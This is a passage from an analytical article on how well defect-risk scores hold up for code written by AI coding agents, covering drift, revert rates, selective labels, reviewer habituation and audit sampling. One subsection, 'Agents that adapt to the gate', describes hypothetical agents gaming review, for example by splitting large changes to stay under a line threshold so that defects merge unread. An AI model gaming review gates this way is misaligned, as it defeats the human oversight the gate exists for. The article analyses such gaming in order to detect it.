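Even the cleaner figure overstates the effect of age, which is real but gradual. It compares a model's AUC on later changes with its AUC on the changes used to fit it, and a model nearly always does worse on changes it has not seen. One of these models lost 7 points in the next quarter. A fairer test compares an old and a new model on the same changes. For OpenStack's fourth quarter, a model fitted to the first quarter reached an AUC of 0.66 and a model fitted to the first three reached 0.71. Across the quarterly tests, using the most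 recent data instead of the oldest raised AUC by 5 to 10 points. On the example day with 200 changes and 40 readings, reviewers would catch about 4.6 of the ten defective changes with an AUC of 0.71 and about 3.9 with an AUC of 0.66.

Risk scores may lose little accuracy in projects that change more slowly. In *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021) first reproduced the original results on Qt and OpenStack, then applied the same design to Mozilla, PostgreSQL and two parts of the Eclipse programming environment. In these four projects, the age of the fitting data made no significant difference. They had switched to random forests, which combine many decision trees, but logistic regression led to the same conclusion. In all four, models fitted to the whole history had AUCs 1 to 2 points higher than models fitted to the latest six months.

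The importance of features fluctuated in these projects too, so the relationship between features and defects probably changed without making the ranking much worse. Jahanshahi and colleagues note that their four projects were not evolving rapidly. A repository where agents open hundreds of branches a week seems closer to OpenStack than to PostgreSQL around 2005, though this is an analogy.

Earlier models that update themselves had mostly allowed only for changes in the share of defective commits. In *Deep Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data for Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Zhao and Chen (2023) summarised human commits from ten projects using principal curves, which are smooth curves through the middle of a cloud of data points. They found that the data also shifted in ways that the changing defect rate did not explain.

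Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam (2023), in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects*, looked for the points where drift begins in 20 projects instead of assuming fixed periods. The share of commits labelled defective in their data ranges from 21% in the database Accumulo to 47% in WordPress. If the two projects differed only in this base rate, a commit with a calibrated 20% risk in Accumulo would have a risk of about 45% in WordPress. A team that buys a score fitted to other companies' code can therefore have miscalibrated scores from the first day.

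In *IRJIT*, Sahar, Bangash and colleagues (2022) plotted the decline of a model that they fitted once, to the first 10% of a project's history, and never updated. They measured it by G-mean, which combines the shares of defective and sound commits that the model classifies correctly. G-mean depends on the threshold for classifying a commit as defective, so it can fall even if the model ranks commits as well as before. A new threshold might have recovered part of the loss.

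### What agents add

When a vendor replaces the model behind an agent, every change the agent opens from then on has, in effect, a new author, whereas a human team changes gradually as engineers leave and learn. A risk score fitted to the previous twelve months has no examples of the new version's work, and the outcomes of that version's first changes may take months to appear. The older studies measured how scores lose accuracy over quarters and years, so they can't show how accurate a score remains when the model is replaced all at once.

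Teams also switch between agents, and new ones spread quickly. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents. Google's agent Jules produced about 210,000 commits in some 17,000 projects within nine months of its launch. Configuration files for Anthropic's Claude Code did not appear in the December 2024 data, but by April 2026 they were in 21,078 projects. Some of that growth is because the later data sets cover more repositories.

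Switching agents can suddenly change the size and style of the code changes a team receives. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that the median pull request had 63 changed lines for OpenAI's Codex and 495 for Claude Code. A team that sends every change of more than 300 lines to a person would therefore flag more than half of the changes from an agent like Claude Code, but less than half from one like Codex. The median share of comments among added lines was 7.6% for Claude Code and zero for Codex, the agent Devin and human authors. If a risk model has learned to associate comments with careful authors, its scores will be misleading for an agent that comments routinely.

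Features that describe the author lose the most accuracy. Some agents commit through their own account, some sign the commit message, some add a suffix to the developer's name, and some leave no trace in the commit. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to autumn 2025. Searching for the agent's own account found only 3.3% of them. Nearly all the others were found by a signature in the message, such as a line naming Claude as co-author.

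Ag 
ents undermine author experience, one of the standard features in risk models. Suppose a developer has 2,000 earlier commits. When an agent works under her name, the risk model treats its changes as the work of a veteran, and her recorded experience grows faster than before even though she is writing less. If the agent has its own account, its recorded experience starts at zero and reaches thousands of commits within months, then stays there when the vendor switches the agent to a new model that has never touched the code. In both cases the number still looks plausible but no longer measures how well somebody knows the system.

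A team might respond by scoring agents' changes separately, but it first has to identify them. Vendors often change their conventions, so detection rules need regular updates. *Agent or Human?* (2026) cites a finding that 5.0% of the pull requests labelled as human in AIDev contain an agent's identifiers. It also lists as open questions how well detectors recognise unseen agents and whether they keep working as agents' behaviour changes.

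Agents also get new kinds of work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that developers use agents mostly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, and that maintainers generally merge work on narrow, clearly defined tasks more often than work that needs a wide understanding of the system. As teams come to trust an agent, they will probably give it harder tasks. If the score's features don't capture that difficulty, the relationship between features and defects shifts, and an ordinary-looking 80-line change becomes riskier than it used to be.

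How a team deploys an agent can matter more than which agent it uses. Khosravani and Mockus found that agents running in the cloud and opening pull requests were associated mainly with new features, while agents working inside a developer's editor and committing directly were associated mainly with maintenance. Moving the same agent from one setting to the other could therefore change the mix of tasks being scored.

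Finally, agents can repeat one mistake in many branches. Suppose a template for adding request limits wrongly counts requests by network address, and an agent applies it to ten pages in one day. The ten changes get almost the same score because their features are almost the same. With an AUC of 0.80, reviewers on the example day would still catch about six of the ten defective changes on average. They would miss all ten less than once in 10,000 days if the defects were unrelated. Because the defects are copies, reviewers will probably read either all ten changes or none, and on about one day in three all ten will merge unread.

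Copies also distort the data behind the score. Ten incidents from one template look like ten pieces of evidence about which changes are risky, but they hold little more information than one. A model may give heavy weight to accidental features of that template, which stop helping it predict risk as soon as someone corrects the template. A reviewer who finds the error once can at least search for the other nine copies. The numbers here are invented, and how often agents repeat a fault across branches needs to be measured.

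### Measured differences between agents

Kraishan makes the broadest comparison of what happens to agents' and people's pull requests after a merge. He started with 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 4,027 by people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in public repositories with more than 100 stars, and followed the merged ones for 90 days.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Odds of a revert relative to people (95% interval) | Median changed lines |
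|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5% | 1 | 52 |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) | 63 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) | 495 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) | 96 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) | 76 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) | 61 |

The gap between agents matters more for a risk score than the gap between agents and people. If a team switched from an agent with Codex's revert rate to one with Devin's, the odds of a revert would be 2.6 times as high. If nothing else changed, code that a previously calibrated score rated at 10% risk would be reverted about 22% of the time, close to the shift in the first worked example.

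The five agents together had a revert rate of about 7.7%, well below the 11.5% for people. But Codex opened about three quarters of the merged pull requests, and the other four agents together had a rate of about 13%. A fall in Codex's share would therefore raise the overall rate even if no agent got worse.

The comparison has weaknesses. People and teams choose which agent to use for which task, so the rates reflect the tasks as well as the agents. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories, and more than half of the agents' merged pull requests came from outside that group. Kraishan detected reverts by looking for commits that were labelled as reverts in their messages and touched the file that the pull request changed most. This method misses rewrites that aren't labelled as reverts. It could also count reverts of other changes to the same file, which may be why the human rate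 is so high.

The agents rank differently on other measures of quality. Static analysis found at least one suspicious security pattern in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, compared with 4.6% of people's and 2.5% of Codex's. Claude Code also had by far the fewest follow-up commits per changed line, with a median of 0.5 per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for people. Both results are partly due to the size of Claude Code's pull requests, since a longer change has more places where a suspicious pattern can appear and more lines to divide the follow-up commits by.

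*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) counted follow-up fixes instead of reverts, and its result was less favourable to agents. It tracked 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones over the same length of time. Both groups came from the same repositories, which makes the comparison better controlled than Kraishan's. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' merges. The two results can both be true, because a fix keeps a change that a revert would remove. For agents' merges, 69.6% of the fixes came from the same agent, so maintainers may find it easier to have an agent repair its work than to remove it. A score that predicts reverts and a score that predicts fixes could therefore drift in opposite directions when a team adopts agents.

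The study also found that agents' changes that later needed a fix looked nearly the same when merged as those that didn't. The clearest signal within a repository was the number of commits in the pull request. If ordinary features separate good changes from bad ones this poorly, a score based on them has little accuracy to lose, and refitting it on newer data won't add much.

Merge rates differ between agents even more than revert rates do, but they are a weaker indicator of defects. In the 489 Python repositories that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged 90% of Codex's closed pull requests and 38% of Devin's. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests, 717 of them manually. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Devin and Copilot worked more often in repositories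 with elaborate procedures, while maintainers more often merged the work of Codex and Cursor without discussion. A predictor fitted to merge decisions can therefore lose accuracy when a project changes its procedures, even if the quality of the code stays the same.

### Evidence that scores may hold up

Some findings suggest that the problem may be smaller than these differences imply. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce a bug, or less likely, though most of the differences were not significant. They also divided the time between the first and last agent pull request in each repository into four equal parts, and found that each agent's merge rate stayed fairly stable across them. This shows that agents didn't become less welcome as a project got used to them. But because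 one part may last a few days in one repository and two months in another, an improvement or decline at a particular model update would be spread over all four parts and largely disappear.

The review-effort predictor by Dao and colleagues also kept its accuracy on an agent that was not in the data used to fit it. But it relies mostly on the size of the change, and large changes take longer to discuss whoever wrote them. There is less reason to expect the link between features and defects to be as stable.

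Pansuriya and colleagues fitted separate models to human pull requests, agent pull requests, and an equal mix of the two to check whether the same patterns hold for both kinds of author. This comparison can identify a score that works for only one group. However, they shuffled pull requests from different dates, so it can't show whether a score becomes less accurate over time.

No published study appears to have fitted a defect score to one agent version's work and measured its accuracy on the next version's. The existing data make this difficult. AIDev labels pull requests by product, not version, so Codex in May 2025 and Codex two months later count as the same author. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, and he cautions that his conclusions may not apply to later versions. He has published his software so that others can repeat the measurements on newer pull requests, which would show whether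 revert rates had changed. To test whether a score still ranks changes correctly, someone would also have to record scores when pull requests are opened and wait for defects to surface.

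## How does acting on a score distort the evidence about it?

A team that acts on a risk score changes the data it needs to judge that score, even if its agents and codebase stay the same. Reviewers read the changes with high scores and correct or reject many of the bad ones, so high-scoring changes cause less trouble after merging than the score predicted. If the team then tests or refits the score on what happened after merging, the result reflects the reviewing as well as the code.

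The distortion grows as organisations use the score for more decisions. At Meta, the Diff Risk Score determines which low-risk diffs can merge through RADAR, the company's automatic review system. Adams and colleagues report that each organisation within the company can set its own threshold. Two diffs with the same score may therefore be treated differently, and their later outcomes are then not comparable.

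### How review hides the risk it removes

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 changes get high risk scores, and reviewers read only those. They find 60 of the 100 defective changes in that group, have the agents correct them, and merge all 1,000. The 9,000 low-scoring changes merge unread.

| | High scores, reviewed | Low scores, unread | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective when opened | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 5 |
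| Defective after merging | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 2 |

High-scoring changes were five times as likely to be defective, but in the merged data they look only twice as risky. The AUC of this two-level score, counting ties as half, appears to be 0.54 instead of 0.63. If the reviewers reject the 60 defective changes instead of having them corrected, the result is almost the same, with 40 of the 940 merged changes defective (4.3%).

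The more defects reviewers catch, the worse the score looks. If reviewers caught 80 of the 100 defective changes, both groups would have a 2% defect rate after merging, and the score would seem uninformative.

The damage comes when the team refits the model on the new data, which lowers the estimated risk of the high-scoring changes to 4%. If the team reviews only changes with an estimated risk of at least 5%, these changes now merge without review, and all 100 defects escape, up from 40. The next refit raises the estimate to 10% again, so reviewers go back to reading these changes. Most teams would refit on a mixture of old and new data, which would make the swings smaller, but the estimate would still be too low for changes that reviewers usually read.

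Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcome data exist, or are comparable, only for cases treated in a certain way. The usual example is bail, where a court can observe whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes selective labels from intervention effects, where the decision changes the outcome, as when a school tutors pupils whom a model expects to fail. Code review produces both, because nobody learns whether a rejected change would have failed, and a corrected change merges without its original defect.

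A model fitted to outcomes recorded after the usual review estimates how often a code change fails after that review, but triage depends on how often the change would fail if nobody read it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains this mismatch for human decisions in general.

The team could add the 60 defects back if reviewers record which comments concerned a real defect. However, this can distort the comparison in the other direction, because nobody searched the unread changes in the same way. Suppose only half of the escaped defects are ever found. The reviewed group then has 80 known defects in 1,000 changes (60 from review and 20 from use), a rate of 8%, while the unread group has 90 in 9,000, a rate of 1%. A true fivefold difference therefore looks eightfold.

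Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that repeated refitting doesn't necessarily correct such errors. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the population they make predictions about, but the proof holds even when the population stays the same. For example, a lender might have two groups of applicants, one making up 90% of the total and the other 10%, all of whom would repay. If the lender starts with a slight preference for the smaller group and lends only to its members, every loan it observes goes to that group and is repaid. Each refit strengthens the preference as far as the model allows, and the lender never learns that the other 90% would also have repaid.

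Software teams are in a somewhat better position than this lender because they can observe what happens to the changes they leave unread, but they don't know how reviewed changes would have turned out without review. Valdrighi and colleagues handle missing outcomes by assuming an upper and lower limit for them and fitting the model to the worst case. In the version of the example where reviewers reject 60 changes, the group's true failure rate lies between 4%, if none of the 60 would have failed, and 10%, if all of them would have. In a simulation of lending, the method gave results close to those of refitting with every outcome known.

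The same difficulty affects the evaluation of a new score. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data available for judging a new decision system come from the system it is meant to replace. A team that compares two scores on last year's merged changes is therefore using changes that the old score helped select for review. This is unfair to a new score that agrees with the old one about what is risky, because review has already removed many of the defects both would have flagged. An audit sample, which picks changes at random for full review, avoids this problem.

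### Outcomes that arrive months or years later

A newly merged change has no label, because the team has to wait to see whether a defect appears. Sahar and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers label a change "defective" as soon as someone traces a defect to it. If no one has done so by the end of a fixed waiting time, they presume the change is sound, and they relabel it if a defect turns up later.

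Chitsazian and colleagues cite an earlier study in which defects took from one day to more than 11 years to discover, with medians usually near or below 90 days. The earlier researchers considered a 90-day wait a good compromise, because a longer wait gives more accurate labels but leaves the model relying on older data. With a median of 90 days, though, half of the defects are still undiscovered when the wait ends.

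This delay conflicts with McIntosh and Kamei's advice to refit on the last three months of data, because recent changes are the most relevant but have the least complete labels. If half of the remaining undiscovered defects are found every 90 days, the team will know of only about 28% of the defects in changes merged evenly over the past 90 days. A true base rate of 5% would then look like 1.4%, and a perfectly calibrated score would seem to overstate the risk more than threefold.

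Security flaws take much longer to surface. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how long vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel took to be repaired after they were introduced, using fixes in which developers had named the commit responsible.

| Time from introduction to fix | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Less than a week | 0.25% |
| A week to a month | 2.51% |
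| A month to a year | 29.20% |
| One to five years | 40.27% |
| More than five years | 27.77% |

About 68% of the vulnerabilities took more than a year to fix. A model trained with a 90-day wait would therefore have learned from at least two thirds of the commits that introduced them as examples of safe code. The true share is probably higher, because the table omits vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet. If a coding agent's vendor replaces the underlying model every few months, most labels of this kind would describe versions no longer in use.

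### Fixes that lead back to the wrong change

When a fix does arrive, the SZZ algorithm and its variants trace the repaired lines back to the commit that last changed them, which may not be the commit that caused the defect. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fix that deletes both a faulty statement and a line that imports a library. The import did no harm, but SZZ can still identify the commit that added it as the source of the defect. Comments and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) can cause similar mistakes. Later variants ignore changes to comments and blank lines, or try to recognise refactoring.

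Agents could make this problem worse, although this is an inference from how the tracing works. Suppose an agent replaces an outdated date function in 60 files, becoming the last author of every line it changes. If one of those lines already contained a mistake, a simple trace from a later fix stops at the agent's commit and labels the migration defective. A model fitted to such labels would overestimate the risk of large mechanical changes.

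Tran and colleagues tested how much the labelling method matters for vulnerability prediction. They identified commits that fix vulnerabilities using official vulnerability records, strict matching rules, a keyword search of commit messages, or a language model. They then traced each fix back to the origin of the vulnerability using developers' own references (available only for Linux), the original SZZ, an SZZ variant designed for vulnerabilities, or a language model. Combining these methods gave 28 data sets from the Linux kernel and OpenSSL, an encryption library. They fitted six kinds of model five times to each data set, producing 840 fitted models.

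The methods often differed on what counted as a fix. In OpenSSL, the strict rules and the language model used the same information but had only 16 fixes in common. The rules found another 113 and the language model another 145. The keyword search found 1,086.

The researchers then estimated what share of vulnerable commits a reviewer would find by reading the 5% to 20% of commits that each model ranked highest. On average, the reviewer would find 38.2% using models trained on fixes from official records, compared with 37.8% for the strict rules, 36.7% for the language model and 34.2% for the keyword search. The keyword search supplied by far the most examples but produced the worst ranking, so the extra labels did not make up for the wrong ones. The tracing method made little difference, as both SZZ variants led to results as good as those from the developers' references and slightly better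 than those from the language model.

For a team with limited time, these results favour identifying real fixes carefully over tracing them with a more sophisticated method. The gains are small, though. The best combination found 39.2% of vulnerable commits and the worst found 32.7%, so even with better labels, reviewers would not read most vulnerable commits. OpenSSL's test labels also came from the same SZZ variant as the best-performing training data, which may have favoured that data. However, the same combination did well on Linux, where the test labels came from developers' references.

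The study doesn't show how labels behave when a score determines which code gets reviewed. If fixes revealed only half of the defects in every group, defect rates of 10% and 2% would be observed as 5% and 1%, and the ranking would stay the same. Selective review distorts the evidence more because it removes defects mainly from the group that the score identified as risky.

### What a merge or rejection records

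A team has approvals and rejections as soon as review ends, without the long wait, and can collect them easily. This makes it tempting to treat a rejected change as defective and a merged one as sound.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* tested that assumption on agents' pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars. Of its 11,048 closed pull requests, 9,799 had human comments, and the researchers read 353 rejected and 364 merged ones from that group. Two people independently classified each pull request, with high agreement.

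| Reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's report that the change did not work | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate, a superseded change or inactivity | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

If a model labelled every rejected pull request as defective, only 36% of those labels would be clearly right. The figure would rise only to 69% if every unexplained rejection were also due to a failure by the agent. The error also differs between agents. Clear failures made up 48% of Codex's rejections but 24% of Devin's, so a model trained on rejections would overestimate Devin's technical failures relative to Codex's. The sample contained only eight rejected pull requests by Claude Code, too few for a comparison.

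Merges hide problems too, because a change that somebody repaired gets the same "merged" label as one that needed no help. In 15.4% of the merged pull requests, a reviewer either asked for revisions that the agent then made or committed corrections directly. Most of this help concerned missing tests, the configuration of automatic checks or the project's conventions, not the code's main function. Reviewers helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests in the sample and one of Codex's 167. If a team later merges changes that need such help without reviewing them, nobody will make the repairs.

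The label's meaning also changes with the share of pull requests that get reviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% early in its observation period to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the figure of about 14% for people's pull requests. Recent merges of agents' code have therefore usually had at least one reviewer, while many early ones had none.

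### Do reviewers become less careful with practice?

Wider coverage doesn't guarantee careful reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reviewers become more lenient towards agents over time. It used 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025 by 400 people in the AIDev collection, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. The median was 17 reviews per person. The study compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

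The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, or from 30.5% to 36.6% with every reviewer weighted equally. It rose for about 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and did not change for 20%. A second analysis pooled all the reviews and sorted them into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time. From the first tenth to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and inline comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

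The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes waiting time, so reviewers may not have spent longer reading.

Yu and colleagues looked for simpler explanations for the rise in approval of agent-written code. The median size of the pull requests barely changed. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which suggests that reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The rise also seemed to follow each reviewer's experience more than the calendar date. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and with so few reviews per person, the two effects are hard to separate.

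Yu and colleagues offer three interpretations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that agents deserve more trust. They may have been overloaded, so that pull requests waited longer and were then usually approved. Or they may have formed a habit of approving with less inspection ("reflexive habituation"). Yu and colleagues favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, whereas better-informed trust should not have changed how closely they inspected the code.

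The evidence for habituation is suggestive but weaker than the paper's title implies. Better code from the agents would also raise approvals and reduce comments. The study did not measure code quality, and all four agents in its main analysis received updates during 2025. Its data end in July 2025, before the release of the models that agents use now. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people did 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

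All three interpretations create the same problem for a risk score. If a team uses "the reviewer requested changes" as its label, a fall from 11.2% to 5.6% halves the apparent risk, but the team can't tell from the label whether the agents improved or the reviewers stopped looking.

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when AI tools joined as reviewers. They covered a longer period, from May 2022 to February 2026, and analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. They compared each project before any generative AI reviewer took part with two later periods, first when language models commented on code and then when agents could also search the repository and run tools.

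Once agents took part in reviews, the time to a decision fell by 2.5 days per thousand changed lines, from 8.5, in projects that had adopted AI reviewers gradually. It fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4, in projects that had adopted agents quickly after little use of the earlier tools. Projects that had already relied heavily on language-model reviewers saw no significant gain. The measure divides time by size, so a large change can look faster to review than a small one that waited equally long, and reviews involving agents were often associated with larger changes.

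The faster decisions did not come with better review quality. Zhong and colleagues measured quality by warning signs in the process, such as very large changes, missing context or a decision that took more than two days. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people and in 78% to 94% of those with AI reviewers. Most of the difference came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI tool that reads every pull request automatically triggers this sign, so the higher rate is weak evidence that reviewing got worse.

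How people took part is more informative about the labels. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, an agent commonly posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote that they could not reproduce the bug but found the change reasonable, and the project merged it. An approval like this depends heavily on the agent's summary, whereas an approval from 2022 usually reflected a person's own reading of the change. A model fitted to both would treat them as the same evidence.

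Neither study counted escaped defects. Yu and colleagues examined people reviewing agents' code, while Zhong and colleagues examined AI reviewers of code by any author, so their results can't be combined into one trend. But they give two separate reasons to doubt that an approval means the same thing from year to year.

### Agents that adapt to the gate

An agent can also make a score less accurate by changing its work in ways that help it pass. Valdrighi and colleagues describe the general problem as strategic classification, in which people get a better prediction from a model by changing the features it uses, without changing the true outcome. Applying this to coding agents and risk scores is an inference, not a measured effect.

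This distortion can arise without anyone intending it. A team may edit an agent's instructions until more of its changes pass without review, or keep only the task templates that pass most often. A vendor may train an agent on records of which changes people merged. These practices all favour code that gets accepted, which may be better code or merely code with features that lead to acceptance.

Suppose half of all changes used to include new tests. Those changes had a defect rate of 2% and the others 8%, for an average of 5%, partly because careful authors wrote more tests. A team then tells its agent to add tests to every change, and the score predicts a 2% defect rate for all of them. If the tests expose mistakes that the agent corrects before submitting, the defect rate may fall to 2%, and the score stays accurate. If the tests only repeat what the code already does, the rate remains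 5%, and the presence of tests no longer distinguishes careful work from careless.

The agent can also avoid a review threshold without making the score wrong. Suppose a team sends every change of more than 300 lines to a reviewer, 10 of every 100 such changes are defective, and reviewers catch 6 of those 10. The agent then learns to split each large change into four smaller ones, all under the limit. If each defect ends up in a single part, 10 of the 400 parts are defective, or 2.5%. A score that rates each part at 2.5% is perfectly calibrated, but all the parts merge without review, so 10 defects escape instead of 4.

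## How can a team detect and repair a failing score?

Merged changes are poor evidence about a risk score because reviewers have already removed many of the defects in the changes it flagged. A team can get better evidence by replaying its change history in date order and by reviewing a random sample of the changes that triage let through.

### Testing in time order

A fair test copies the conditions of real use. The team picks a cutoff date, fits the model using only the information available on that date, and tests it on changes from the next period.

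A team that waits 90 days before it presumes a change sound can test how a score fitted on 1 July would have performed. It fits the model to changes merged up to 2 April, since there had been at least 90 days to find their defects. It then scores the changes merged from July to September and computes the result at the end of December, when the last of them have also had 90 days. A change merged in March whose defect was found in August must be listed as sound in the fitting data, because the team believed it was sound on 1 July.

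The team should report the result separately for each agent version. In this invented example, the vendor replaced the model behind the agent at the start of September.

| Agent version | Changes tested | Defects predicted | Defects found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,200 | 58 | 60 | 0.78 |
| New | 400 | 17 | 36 | 0.64 |

The score is accurate for the old version but understates the new version's risk by half. This error looks mild when the two versions are combined, with 75 defects predicted and 96 found. The new version's AUC of 0.64 is based on only 36 defects and is uncertain by about 0.10 either way, so the drop in ranking is less certain than the drop in calibration.

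A random split would hide this because it puts changes by both versions into the fitting data. The model then learns patterns in the new version's changes before the test, which is impossible in the week a new version arrives. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) used 120 TypeScript repositories to measure the effect of the split on a related task, predicting which new lines of code developers will later remove. The measure was concordance, the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance.

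When he assigned whole files at random to fitting or testing, concordance was 0.83. It fell to about 0.75 when he kept all lines from the same commit together, and to 0.72 when he fitted the model on past data and tested it on the following six months. Every feature was known when the line was written, so none directly included future information. The 0.83 was inflated mainly because lines added by the same commit tend to have the same outcome, and splitting by file can put some of them in the fitting data and others in the test data. Copies of one agent's mistake in many branches could inflate the result of a random test in the same way.

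Testing at one cutoff date is not enough either. Across five cutoffs from July 2022 to July 2024, Gurov's concordance for removal ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were removing code at the time.

Time-ordered tests often fit the model to less data than random tests do, which can lower the result by itself. *Which Leakage Types Matter* (2026) separates this effect from the effect of time with a control that uses the same amounts of fitting data but shuffles the order. Only the gap between this control and the time-ordered test counts as an effect of time.

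*KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of testing defect predictors on human commits from 11 Apache projects. The table shows the average AUC.

| Model | Random split | Fitted once, tested on later commits | Refitted as commits arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.754 | 0.706 | 0.716 |
| Gradient-boosted decision trees | 0.810 | 0.747 | 0.768 |
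| Logistic regression on added lines only | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.750 |

The random split overstated the first two models' performance by 0.05 to 0.06 compared with a single fit tested on later commits. The one-feature model showed no such difference, perhaps because it has little to memorise.

### The audit sample

Time-ordered testing still relies on the defects that somebody happened to find, whereas reviewers check every change in an audit sample for defects.

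Suppose 10,000 changes scored below the review threshold last quarter. Reviewers read 300 of them, chosen at random, and find six defective, a rate of 2%. At that rate, the 10,000 changes contain an estimated 200 escaped defects, or 194 once the agents have corrected the six that the audit caught.

Six is a small count, so the estimate needs an interval. With d defects in n reviews, p̂ = d/n and z = 1.96, the 95% interval by Wilson's method, which works well for small counts, is

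[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For six defects in 300 reviews, it runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, or from roughly 90 to 430 escaped defects.

The team can also use the audit to calculate what share of all defects its triage sends to a person. If reviewers read another 1,000 changes with high scores and found 60 of them defective, triage sent them 60 of about 260 defects, or 23%. The interval runs from 12% to 40%. The labels in both groups come from reviewers' findings, so this comparison avoids the distortion in merged data. The labels are also available as soon as the review ends, rather than 90 days later.

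An audit counts only the defects its reviewers notice. If they catch 60% of them, a figure of 200 escaped defects means the true number is about 330. The definition of a defect also needs to stay the same between audits, especially if reviewers start using AI tools. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such tools led reviewers to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity defects. A team that counts every issue could therefore see its audit rate rise even though the score works as well as before.

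A team that reads 40 changes a day and reserves four of those readings for the audit needs 75 working days to audit 300 changes. A rise from six defects to 12 in the next 300 audit reviews could easily be chance, but a rise to 18 would be hard to explain that way. An audit of this size can therefore detect a tripling of escapes, but can't reliably detect a doubling.

### Unequal sampling and repeated mistakes

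A team may want to audit some low-score changes more heavily than others, such as those that touch logins or payments. It must then weight each defect by the inverse of the chance that the audit would select that change:

estimated defects = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum covers the audited changes, yᵢ is 1 if change i is defective and 0 if not, and πᵢ is its probability of selection.

For example, the team might audit 2% of 9,000 ordinary changes and 12% of 1,000 sensitive ones, or 180 and 120 reviews. If it finds two defects in the first group and six in the second, it estimates 2/0.02 + 6/0.12 = 150 defects in total. Without weights, scaling up eight defects in 300 reviews to all 10,000 changes would give 267, because the team deliberately sampled more heavily where defects were common. The formula works only if the team records each πᵢ when it draws the sample and no πᵢ is zero.

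The interval also assumes that the audited changes are independent. When Gurov accounted for correlation between lines in the same repository, the intervals around his 15 estimated effects became 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and only six remained statistically significant.

An agent's work can have the same problem. Suppose the 300 audited changes come from 30 task templates, ten from each, and defects within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction is to divide the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 reviews give about as much information as 55 independent ones. The interval for escaped defects would widen from 90–430 to about 40–990. Auditing one or two changes from each of many templates gives more information for the same number of reviews.

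### Why incidents are too rare to track

If an audit finds no defects, the true defect rate may still be well above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of finding no defects in n independent reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 reviews find no defects, the rate is therefore at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Gurov checked 100 lines that his program had counted as deleted and found none still in the code, so by the same rule at most about 3% of its recorded deletions were false.

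A team learns little about serious incidents from a limit of 1%. In the earlier illustration from Meta, unflagged changes cause incidents at a rate of 0.089%. An audit of 300 such changes would have a 77% chance of including none that causes an incident. If the rate tripled, that chance would still be 45%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would have to read 3,000 changes without finding a defect that would cause an incident, and they would have to recognise such defects from the code alone.

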